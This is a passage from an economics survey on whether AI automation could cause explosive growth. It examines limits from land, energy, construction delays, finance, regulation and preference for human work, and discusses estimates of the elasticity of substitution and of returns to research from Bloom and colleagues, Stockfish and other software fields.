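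Benjamin Jones proposes a similar approach for individual research tasks. PaperBench, a 2025 test of whether AI can reproduce published machine-learning research, already divides 20 papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Experimenters could vary the quality of work on some of these tasks and measure how this affects the final result. This would estimate σ between tasks in one field, although reproducing a known result may have fewer bottlenecks than discovering a new one.

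## Land, energy and investment as limits

If machines could do every job, in research as well as production, labour would no longer limit growth, but factories would still need land, and chips would still need electricity and metals. Some of these inputs exist in fixed amounts, which can stop growth altogether. Others can grow only as fast as companies can build power stations and chip plants, which usually only delays growth.

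### Inputs that investment cannot increase

Let F be an input in fixed supply, such as land, mineral deposits or sites for power stations:

Y = A K^β F^(1−β)

K now includes the machines that do people's work, and 1−β is the share of income that goes to the owners of F. Without technical progress, this is the Solow-Swan model with land in place of labour, so growth eventually stops.

The table shows how much growth comes first. It assumes 20% saving, 5% depreciation and initial output of 0.4 per unit of capital, so capital initially grows by 3% a year. In the last two columns, total factor productivity (TFP) also improves by 1.33% a year.

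| Fixed factor's share of income | Rise in output before growth stops, constant technology | Growth after 50 years, improving technology | Long-run growth, improving technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never stops | 12% | no limit |
| 5% | 7,600-fold | 9% | 27% |
| 20% | 6.6-fold | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| One third | 2.6-fold | 3.8% | 4% |

Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5% and find that it is hardly rising. In their formula, long-run growth is the growth rate of TFP divided by 1−β, where β is the share of accumulable inputs. If automation raises β from 33% to 95%, long-run growth rises from 2% to 27% a year in this example. However, the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate, and after a century it is growing by about 15% a year.

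If the economy also funds automated research, growth accelerates when r + β exceeds 1, meaning that the return to research (r) is greater than the fixed factor's share (1 − β). With a return of 0.32, the fixed factor's share has to be below 0.32. A share of 5% delays the singularity in the equation only slightly, from 27 years to 31 when growth starts at 15%. With that share, machines would need to do only about 16% of the research (0.05/0.32) in the Cobb-Douglas case.

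### When nothing can replace the fixed input

Today's 5% share is a reliable guide only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between F and everything else is 1. If σ is lower, the share of F rises as machines become abundant. Let Z be the productivity of F, for example the output that an economy gets from each unit of energy:

Y = [a (AK)^ρ + (1−a)(ZF)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

When σ is below 1, F limits output as scarce labour did before automation. As machines accumulate, output approaches a constant times ZF and can then grow only as fast as Z.

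The next table shows the ceiling if Z stays constant and F starts with 5% of income. The middle column shows roughly when growth stops accelerating, which happens once F's share reaches about a quarter. That threshold is lower than a third because technology now improves only the other inputs.

| σ between F and other inputs | Rise in output when acceleration ends | Maximum rise in output |
|---|---|---|
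| 0.3 | 2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 20-fold |
| 0.7 | 40-fold | 1,100-fold |

Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ for energy are often far below 1 over short periods but considerably higher over long ones. A data centre illustrates why. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which additional power infrastructure accounts for $0.4 billion. Yet the other $7.8 billion produces nothing until the power arrives, so power's small share of costs is a poor guide to how much damage a sudden shortage could do. Over several years, the owner can build a gas plant, choose another site or buy more efficient chips.

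Research can also raise Z. Trammell and Korinek suggest that resources have kept a low share of income only because technology has continually made them more productive. But if output depends entirely on Z, and the return to research on Z is below 1, growth eventually slows even in a fully automated economy. They still expect a substantial period of acceleration first, because resources start with a small share of income.

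### How much room is left

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources must eventually limit output and ask whether they would do so before growth reached 30% a year. They estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people use, but elsewhere in the same paper they give a ratio of ten thousand. Trammell and Korinek put it at more than five thousand. If energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, the lowest estimate would allow 26 years of growth and the highest 35.

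Land would run out sooner. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion, or 16 years of growth at 30% a year. These are calculations of physical limits, and in practice nobody would build on all the habitable land. But they also assume that the economy never learns to use land or energy more efficiently. Metals seem less of a problem. Trammell and Korinek point out that the rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so a society with enough energy could keep extracting them.

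An unexpected bottleneck is harder to rule out. Growth has accelerated about 30-fold since the beginning of farming, and Erdil and Besiroglu count one new bottleneck in that time, the slowdown in population growth. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth accelerates tenfold, but one event is very weak evidence for such a rule. They estimate a lower probability, between 10% and 33%, that land, energy or slow capital accumulation would block explosive growth, partly because current estimates of returns to scale are well above the 0.68 that acceleration requires.

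### Construction delays

Most growth models let an economy turn savings into working machines immediately. Erdil and Besiroglu test this assumption with a model in which investment, I, adjusts gradually to the amount that people save:

dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η(sY − I)

The average delay is 1/η years. Let g₀ be the growth rate that the economy would have without delays or depreciation. The actual long-run growth rate is

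g = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4g₀/η) − 1)

| Average delay | Growth if g₀ is 30% | Growth if g₀ is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| 1 year | 24% | 62% |
| 2 years | 21% | 50% |
| 5 years | 16% | 36% |
| 10 years | 13% | 27% |

When η equals g₀, which corresponds to a delay of 3.3 years in the middle column, growth falls to 62% of its rate without the delay. Erdil and Besiroglu think the delay is likely to be a few years and consider its effect small compared with their other uncertainties. But growth in their main example of AI workers is almost exactly 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, so even a one-year delay would take it below that threshold.

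Even with delays, actual growth keeps rising if better technology keeps raising g₀, but it rises more slowly than g₀. Once g₀ is very high, quadrupling it only doubles actual growth.

Building quickly also costs more, because suppliers run short of parts and skilled workers. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, adds a cost that rises with the square of the speed of expansion. If an economy installs new capital equal to a fraction x of its existing stock, it has to spend

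x + a x²/2

per unit of existing capital, where a is roughly the number of years in which the stock could double without serious extra costs. Take a to be three years, as an illustration. Installing 8% a year, as an ordinary economy might, costs 12% more than the capital itself. Installing 35%, enough for 30% growth after depreciation, costs 53% more. In the example of AI workers, where a dollar of capital produces $1.51 of output a year, the saving rate required for 30% growth rises from 23% to 35%. GATE assumes that costs rise even more steeply for computing hardware.

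### What current construction shows

GATE cites an estimate that chip plants take 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. A data centre can open in two to three years, but power networks take longer, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. Delays of two to five years are therefore plausible and, going by the table, would cut growth of 30% to between 16% and 21%. AI might shorten the planning and much of the work, but we cannot tell from today's projects by how much.

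Limited power supply is already delaying data centre construction in the United States. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that power supplied to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of capacity in 2025, so 19% growth from that level uses about half of each year's new capacity. An insurance executive quoted in the article expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to miss their developers' timelines of one to two years.

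IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will rise by 3.6% in 2026, or about 1,000 terawatt-hours. If electricity use rose in proportion to output, a world economy growing by 30% a year would need to add 8,600 terawatt-hours in the first year. Part of the gap reflects lower demand rather than limits on construction, because the economy is not growing by 30%. Data centres' electricity use has grown much faster than the total, rising by 17% in 2025, according to IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*.

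These shortages have restrained the forecasts despite the investment boom. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory chips and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks, and keeps its outlook for 2030 close to the previous year's. But IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a possible higher path after 2030 if investment relieves the bottlenecks, as one would expect for an input that is slow to build but not fixed.

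Economies have occasionally built up capital quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, and argue that doubling the 15% rate is not far-fetched if AI helps with construction. But China was installing machines that other countries had already designed. AI investment has grown faster. Capital spending by five large US technology companies rose from $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, an average of about 33% a year, and Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. However, a small sector can grow by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

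### Who pays for the machines

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share of GDP than the investment booms in canals, railways, electricity or telecommunications took, but only about a quarter of the 14% of output that goes to AI workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's example.

Finance could slow further investment. The five companies' spending is set to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they rely increasingly on leases and outside lenders. Those lenders are exposed to uncertain demand for AI and to chips that may soon be obsolete. If lenders lost confidence, investment could fall long before the economy ran out of savings.

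In the usual model of household saving, a low saving rate would not permanently prevent growth from accelerating. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can replace people and keep improving. The return on capital then keeps rising, which increases the reward for saving. Saving could fall fast enough to stop the acceleration only if people's dislike of uneven consumption over time increased without limit as they became richer. That is a strong condition, but the result assumes that households foresee the returns and can invest freely.

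### Natural resources and wages

A fixed factor can strongly affect wages even if it hardly affects growth. If no factor is fixed, abundant machines raise wages unless machines and people are perfect substitutes. When land and energy are fixed, additional machines also leave less of them for workers to use, which lowers what each worker adds to output.

Trammell and Korinek derive the result for an economy in which natural resources have a constant share of income and all technical progress improves machines. Wages rise only if ρ is below the combined income share of capital and labour, which means that σ, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, must be below 1 divided by the resource share. This threshold is 20 if the resource share is 5%, and 5 if it is 20%. The table shows wages after output has grown 100-fold, as a multiple of their starting level.

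| σ between people and machines | No fixed factor | Resource share of 5% | Resource share of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| infinite | 1 | 0.78 | 0.32 |

If people and machines are perfect substitutes, wages fall even though output has risen 100-fold. Even if technology improved people and machines equally, wages would stagnate in the long run, whereas they would grow without a fixed factor.

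If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between resources and all other inputs is below 1, the outlook for workers is worse. As machines accumulate, the share of income going to the owners of land and energy approaches 100%, so even machine owners' income falls relative to that of landowners.

### Regulation

Governments could keep people in jobs that machines can do. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of laws against unsupervised AI in courtrooms and hospitals. In a task model, legally requiring human work has the same effect as machines being unable to do the task. Governments could also restrict large training runs or use copyright law to limit training data.

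Restrictions on AI development are easier to enforce when it requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu expect this advantage to fade as better algorithms and chips make training cheaper. The human brain shows that human-level ability does not inherently require much energy or data, so a lasting ban might eventually need surveillance on an unprecedented scale. They also expect countries to want AI for its economic and military value. They compare AI restrictions to nuclear arms control, which slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, rather than to the much stricter regulation of nuclear power.

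They also cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the country banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans. This is good evidence that valuable technology is hard to keep within one country. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict the use of a technology at home, since Britain never tried to stop its own factories from using the machines.

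Arshad reports that in November 2026, US voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Data centres had raised electricity prices in some regions, and in four power grids they paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025. People who live near the sites bear many of the costs and receive few of the gains, so the economic incentives that Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise are weaker for them. Developers can look for other locations or share more of the money, so local votes seem more likely to delay development than to block it permanently. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate a 10% to 33% chance that regulation would block explosive growth.

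### Preference for human work

Work that customers want only from a person, such as therapy or championship chess, acts like a task that is never automated. Erdil and Besiroglu measure its effect by assuming that everything else becomes unlimited and displaced workers move into human-only services. The table adds the case in which displaced workers stay idle. σ measures how easily consumers replace human services with other goods.

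| Share of tasks reserved for people | σ = 0.33, workers idle | σ = 0.33, workers move | σ = 0.71, workers idle | σ = 0.71, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5-fold | 89-fold | 1,800-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 3.2-fold | 32-fold | 320-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold | 130-fold |

Erdil and Besiroglu consider a share of 5% to 10% and a σ of about 0.7 realistic, which would allow output to rise by a factor of thousands. Even their pessimistic case, with a 25% share and a σ of one third, gives an eightfold rise, which would take about eight years at 30% annual growth. If displaced workers stayed idle, output would only double, which would take less than three years at that rate. Their reply is therefore convincing if σ is near 0.7, but depends heavily on retraining if σ is near one third.

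They add that chip production, energy use and military power could keep growing rapidly even after growth in measured output slowed. Restrepo (2025) goes further, arguing that some non-essential work can stay entirely human without holding back growth. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that a preference for human work blocks explosive growth at only 1% to 10%.

### The odds given in 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu judged in 2023 that explosive growth by the end of the century was about as likely as not, which they define as a probability of 33% to 66%. The estimate assumes that AI able to do most or all human work arrives this century. They count growth as explosive only if world output exceeds its highest previous level by 30% within a year, so a rapid recovery from a disaster would not count.

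The even odds depend on how the objections relate to one another. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine, and give five a 10% to 33% chance each of blocking explosive growth. These five are regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, difficulty in making AI do what people intend, and growth that official statistics fail to record. The other four get 1% to 10% each. If the objections were independent, the midpoints of these ranges would imply only about a 24% chance that none of them blocks explosive growth.

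Erdil and Besiroglu reach a higher figure because they expect the objections to be correlated, so that if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. Several require a low elasticity of substitution. Large numbers of highly capable AI systems could also find ways around many bottlenecks at once, if they turn out to be very good at solving problems. This is a reasonable argument for a probability above 24%, but how far above is a matter of judgement. The estimate also predates the current power shortages and ballot defeats, which strengthen two of the objections. It predates the fall in chip prices since 2023 as well, which weakens the case that AI workers would cost too much.

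## Estimating substitution and the return to research

Most of the results so far depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which determines how much scarce inputs hold back output, and the return to research, r, which determines whether better technology speeds up its own improvement. Economists can't observe either one directly, so they infer σ from how firms respond to prices and r from how much research it took to make past progress.

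### Inferring substitution from wages and income shares

The equation that Whitfill and Wu used for AI companies also applies to ordinary firms that combine labour and capital:

log(K/L) = σ log(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. Economists can therefore estimate σ by comparing capital per worker at different relative prices. They can also use income shares, because the same condition implies

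log(pK/wL) = (σ−1) log(w/p) + constant

where pK is capital's income and wL is labour's. The table shows what happens if wages rise by 10% relative to the price of capital.

| σ | Capital per worker | Capital's income relative to labour's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +2.9% | −6.5% |
| 0.5 | +4.9% | −4.7% |
| 1 | +10% | no change |
| 1.25 | +12.7% | +2.4% |

σ is below 1 if labour's share of income rises when labour becomes more expensive, and above 1 if the share falls. Both methods need a price for capital, p. Most firms own their machines rather than rent them, so economists have to estimate p from purchase prices, interest rates, depreciation and expected changes in price.

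Technology causes a more serious problem. If B is the efficiency of capital and A the efficiency of labour, the first equation becomes

log(K/L) = σ log(w/p) + (σ−1) log(B/A) + constant

Suppose that over several decades wages double relative to the price of capital, and capital per worker doubles too. This fits σ = 1 with no change in relative efficiency, but it fits every other value of σ equally well if A has doubled relative to B. National trends alone therefore cannot identify σ. Researchers also need either price differences unrelated to technology or an assumption about how technology changed.

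### Why the estimates disagree

Most estimates of σ between capital and labour are below 1, including the three that Jones and Tonetti cite. Sebastian Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3 in a 2022 meta-analysis, Alwyn Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7.

Young estimates σ from a production function with capital, labour and intermediate goods, which are the materials and services that firms buy from one another. Oberfield and Raval estimate σ for a typical factory by comparing US factories in places with different wages. They then add the effect of customers switching from labour-intensive to capital-intensive producers, which makes σ higher for manufacturing as a whole. Gechert and colleagues combine thousands of earlier estimates, which average about 0.9. They attribute most of the gap between 0.9 and 0.3 to journals' preference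 for striking results, to comparisons between countries, and to studies that omit the equation for firms' choice of capital.

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated a higher σ of about 1.25 in 2014 by comparing long-run trends across countries. Labour's share of income fell more where the price of machines and other investment goods fell more, which implies a σ above 1 if nothing else differed systematically between the countries. But countries where machines became cheaper quickly may also have automated quickly, or changed in other ways that reduced labour's share, and the estimate would then attribute those effects to substitution. The estimates below 1 have better support because they use differences in local wages, which are less likely to reflect such changes.

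### What past machines can reveal about AI

Automation could explain part of the disagreement. When wages rise, firms use more machines for the tasks that machines already do, and they also automate new tasks. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.3, machines do half of all tasks, and relative wages rise by 10%. With a fixed division of tasks, capital per worker rises by 2.9%. If firms also automate another 1% of all tasks, bringing the machines' share to 51%, capital per worker rises by roughly another 4%. An economist who observes the total increase of 7% will estimate a σ of about 0.7. If firms automate another 2% of all tasks instead, the estimate is about 1.1. Firms have more time to automate over the periods covered by studies of long-run trends, so these studies may find a higher σ even if tasks are just as hard to substitute for one another.

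Jones and Tonetti conclude that the measured σ between capital and labour is an upper bound on σ between tasks, which justifies their choice of 0.3. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how far below the bound the true value lies.

It also explains an odd result. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the efficiency of capital, B, fell by 1.0% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023, while the efficiency of labour, A, rose by 2.3%. Young had found the same pattern. As in the earlier task model, automation acts like a rise in A, and spreading the same capital over more tasks shows up as a fall in B, even though machines did not get worse.

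Past estimates are therefore too high for calculating how much the remaining human tasks limit output, which depends on the lower σ between tasks. But they are probably too low for predicting how easily AI could replace people, because they are based on machines such as looms, lorries and office computers, each of which could take over only a few tasks. A machine that could learn most jobs would let firms automate many more tasks in response to the same change in prices.

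In the earlier calculation, where AI does a third of the economy's tasks infinitely well and displaced workers stay idle, output rises by 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 158% if σ is 0.7.

### The income share of computers

Computers are a useful test because they have already become enormously cheaper. If σ is above 1, their share of income should have risen. It rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3% of US private business income, but then fell to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti argue that this fall is what we would expect if σ is below 1, and that it may be evidence about how AI will affect the economy.

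The small size of the fall complicates this interpretation. Suppose computing became 100 times cheaper relative to other goods after 2000. If σ were 0.3 and firms used computers for the same tasks throughout, the share would have fallen from 4.3% to about 0.2%. It fell only to 3.0%, which implies a σ of 0.92 if the set of tasks was fixed. σ could still be 0.3, but only if new tasks for computers would by themselves have raised the share about 17-fold.

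New uses matter, since the share rose in the late 1990s while computing was getting cheaper. The computer share is therefore good evidence against a σ well above 1, but we cannot use it to tell 0.3 from 0.9. The figures come from a 2024 data release, so they exclude most of the recent boom in AI data centres.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Besides examining σ, Nordhaus asked what else should change in economic data if information technology were about to make growth accelerate sharply. An early version of his paper listed seven indicators, and Futurism reported that the economy met two of them. The published 2021 version has six, and Nordhaus again concludes that a singularity is not near.

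The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the six tests every month. The table shows the readings from 1 July 2026.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Reading |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | not tracked, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | strong evidence |
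| Capital rises relative to output | not tracked, because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share rises | one strong and two mild readings |
| More productivity growth is missing from official statistics | not tracked, because no regular data exist |

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because AI could first raise it and later lower it. Companies might build a lot of computing capacity before it produces much, but each unit of capital would eventually produce more in an economy that runs on machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example of AI workers, the ratio falls from 3.5 years of output to about eight months.

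The lab also added indicators, bringing the total to 12. Real interest rates and electricity generation give mild evidence, while growth in output and in total energy use is neutral. Two indicators measure the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital, counting all its suppliers. A share of 100% would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human work, which the models of rapid growth require. The share for electronics is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share for any industry is lower than it was earlier this century.

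Two indicators give strong evidence, four give mild evidence and six are neutral, which the lab does not consider decisive. The two strong readings are weaker evidence than the label suggests. For each series, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, holds it flat at its 2010 level and simulates how far the series could have drifted from there by chance. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. Because the baseline is flat, a series that keeps rising as it did before modern AI can count as strong evidence. According to the lab's notes, both strong indicators (capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets) are continuing earlier upward trends.

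If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would, on average, show at least mild evidence by chance. Six do, but several of them measure nearly the same thing. The neutral growth readings are weak evidence about the more distant future, because accelerating growth can look steady for decades in noisy data.

### How Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity

Many of the earlier calculations use a value of about one third for r, which comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. This ratio would be constant if φ were 1.

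They measure the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of such people that the money could hire. Unlike a head count, this measure gives more weight to better-paid researchers and includes spending on equipment. Wages rise with technology, so without dividing by them, research productivity would appear to fall even in an economy where ideas were no harder to find.

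Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017, working-paper version) calculate research productivity for the whole US economy by dividing the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) by research effort. Between the 1930s and the years after 2000, research effort rose 23-fold, while TFP growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year.

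The return to research follows from the idea equation. With λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(φ−1), so it falls at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. TFP grew by about 1.5% a year, which gives

1−φ = 5.1% / 1.5% = 3.4

r = 1/3.4 = 0.29

The published version puts 1−φ at 3.1 and r at 0.32, according to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*.

The assumption that λ is 1 has little effect on r, because when growth is fairly steady, r is close to the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, whatever λ is. If λ were 0.5, so that doubling the number of researchers produced only 41% more discoveries, 1−φ would be about 2 and r would be 0.25.

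### Moore's law and other cases

Bloom and colleagues' best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. They added up research spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. By 2014, maintaining that growth rate took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971.

The table compares this with some of their other cases, with λ = 1 assumed throughout. The ranges for crops come from using two definitions of relevant research.

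| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | 1−φ | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Sales of listed US companies, three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though chips have by far the highest return to research. Each 1% improvement in chips made further progress only about 0.2% harder, but chips improved so much more than the economy did that these small effects added up to a faster decline. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips grew so fast that research was worth paying for even as it became less productive.

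The return of 5, which matters so much in Davidson and colleagues' model, is based on transistor counts, only one measure of progress in computing.

### Criticism of the measure, and replies

One long-standing objection is that the number of products may grow along with the number of researchers. Each product would then have as many researchers as before, and research on it could be as productive as ever despite the steep decline in the national figures. To test this, Bloom and colleagues studied individual products and companies. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies in their sample. However, research on cotton became 1.3% more productive a year by one of two measures, and research on two categories of cancer became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then less productive. These exceptions are too few to support the idea that research productivity is generally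 constant.

Critics also question which research to count. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold increase in the effort behind Moore's law, because Intel was tiny in 1971. The narrowest measure that includes the whole industry gives an eightfold increase. Research productivity falls sharply under every measure, which is good evidence that the decline is not an artefact but weaker evidence for any particular value of r. If the eightfold figure is right, r for chips is about 7 instead of 5.

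Discoveries in other fields can also improve chips. Bloom and colleagues reply that such help would make chip research look more productive, so it cannot explain the decline in research productivity. Their argument holds if outside help was constant or growing. If it shrank, research within the industry would look less productive than it was.

The quality of researchers raises a similar problem. Dividing by wages should correct for a fall in average talent, since less talented researchers earn less. But Ekerdt and Wu argue that this correction may be inadequate, as Erdil and colleagues note. The higher return of about 3/5 mentioned earlier is based on this argument.

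The measure of progress is also uncertain. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as the output that measured capital and labour cannot explain. The result therefore depends on their assumptions about education, income shares and prices. Erdil and colleagues give an example from China, where one study found TFP growth of 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, while another data set implies growth of around zero. US data are much less disputed, but the numerator of r still depends on a model.

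Even accurate measures of effort and progress might not show that ideas are harder to find, because companies may have shifted towards defensive research that protects their market position without improving technology. Bloom and colleagues mention this possibility, and acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The title of a later paper, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, makes the same distinction. The distinction matters for models of automated research because AI researchers could avoid wasteful competition between companies more easily than a real shortage of undiscovered ideas.

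Studies based on patents give different estimates again. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function*, a study of international patents by Michael Porter and Scott Stern (2000), found that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to its stock of ideas, which corresponds to φ = 1. But a patent count gives minor improvements the same weight as major inventions, and changes in patent law can alter the count without any change in research. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, by Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), used US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimated a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between research equipment and researchers. This is between the two extreme estimates for AI laboratories. If it also holds for AI researchers, adding more of them would eventually achieve little without more equipment.

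### What the US data cannot show

Erdil and colleagues examined how much we can learn about research from the US productivity record. They added random shocks to the idea equation, so that a decade of slow productivity growth could be due to chance rather than to ideas becoming harder to find. They fitted this equation to Bloom and colleagues' data for 1948 to 2014. Their best estimate of r is 0.25, a little below the published 0.32.

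If the return to research is 0.25 rather than 0.32, growth would still accelerate in a fully automated economy, but more slowly. Output would have to rise 32-fold, rather than 17-fold, for the growth rate to double.

The separate estimates of λ and φ are much less precise. The best fit has λ = 1.33 and 1−φ = 5.42, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51. Research effort and TFP both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data distinguish the two parameters only about as well as three independent observations would.

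This matters for how quickly the economy would respond to automated research. With r at one third, a sudden tenfold increase in research effort would raise technology growth tenfold if λ is 1 but only 1.6-fold if λ is 0.2. The smaller increase would last longer. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort and only weak ones to the stock of ideas, which suggests the smaller response.

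The data do not clearly show that research effort affected TFP. A test of whether λ differs from zero gives a p-value of 0.13, so a result at least this strong would occur about 13% of the time even if research effort had no effect. The estimate of λ, 0.25, is reasonably precise (with a standard error of 0.056) only if one already assumes that λ is positive.

Erdil and colleagues think this strengthens Alexey Guzey and colleagues' earlier criticism of the research measure. Two smooth upward trends contain little information about cause and effect, so confidence that more research would speed up growth has to come from other evidence, such as the histories of particular technologies. This does not imply that research is useless, which would be very hard to believe given where new technologies come from.

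### Returns to software research

Software is important because AI could improve it without waiting for new factories. Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured its efficiency by how much less computing a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. They measured research effort by counting the tests that volunteers' computers run each day to check proposed changes.

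The estimated return to research in the Stockfish data is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Research effort has a statistically significant effect in these data (p = 0.004), unlike in the US data. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model with research effort as under a model without it, which is useful but not overwhelming evidence for including it.

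Dividing the annual growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency (55%) by that of the number of tests (23%) would have given a return of 2.4 instead of 0.83. This shortcut works only when technology is growing at the steady rate that its research effort can sustain. At a return of 0.83, testing growth of 23% a year would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish's progress should eventually slow.

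For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They combined each rate with the number of people publishing papers in the field and with broad initial assumptions about the parameters.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Median return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
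| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning and scheduling) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, the threshold at which fully automated software research could accelerate by itself if computing power did not limit it. But three of their ranges extend below 1, and the Stockfish estimate is below 1, though it doesn't rule out a higher value. The only range entirely above 1, the one for SAT solvers, has a weak basis. Its doubling time comes from combining a study's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with a two-year doubling time for hardware.

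The direction of cause and effect is uncertain in all of these fields. Researchers may move into an area because it is progressing quickly, and Erdil and colleagues could not find a source of variation in research effort that would separate this effect from the effect of research on progress. They note that the resulting bias could make the estimates too high or too low.

Leaving out computing power is more likely to make the estimated return too high. Suppose a field's efficiency grows by 60% a year, its number of researchers by 40% and the computing power for its experiments by 100%. Counting only researchers gives a return of 1.5, which is above the threshold for acceleration. If researchers and computing power contribute equally, research effort grows by 70% a year and the return is 0.86, which is below the threshold.

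## Growth simulations fitted to data

To forecast growth, economists combine estimates like these in a model of the whole economy, fit the model to data and run it forward. The forecasts range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra productivity growth a year to infinite income around 2060. They are based on different evidence, such as how people use AI today, how quickly machines took over work in the past, or how fast computing power is growing, and they include different feedback loops.

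### Ten-year estimates from 2024

The simplest forecasts add up the cost savings on each task that AI affects, weighted by the task's share of spending. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, write the rule as

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labour's share of income, m is the share of human work that AI can affect, and d is the share of that work in which people use AI. The natural logarithm of the factor by which productivity rises where people use AI is a, so a = 0.45 means a gain of 57%. If AI can affect 30% of work, people use it for 40% of that, and a is 0.45, TFP rises by about 3.2%. The elasticity of substitution does not appear because the rule is an approximation for small changes. The rule holds in any efficient economy with constant returns to scale.

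Daron Acemoglu made this method popular with *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. That same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, his estimate amounts to a gain of less than 1%, and theirs to about 7%. Under the rule, if AI makes people 35% more productive in the work it affects, it must affect just under 6% of all work to produce a 1% gain and almost 40% to produce a 7% gain.

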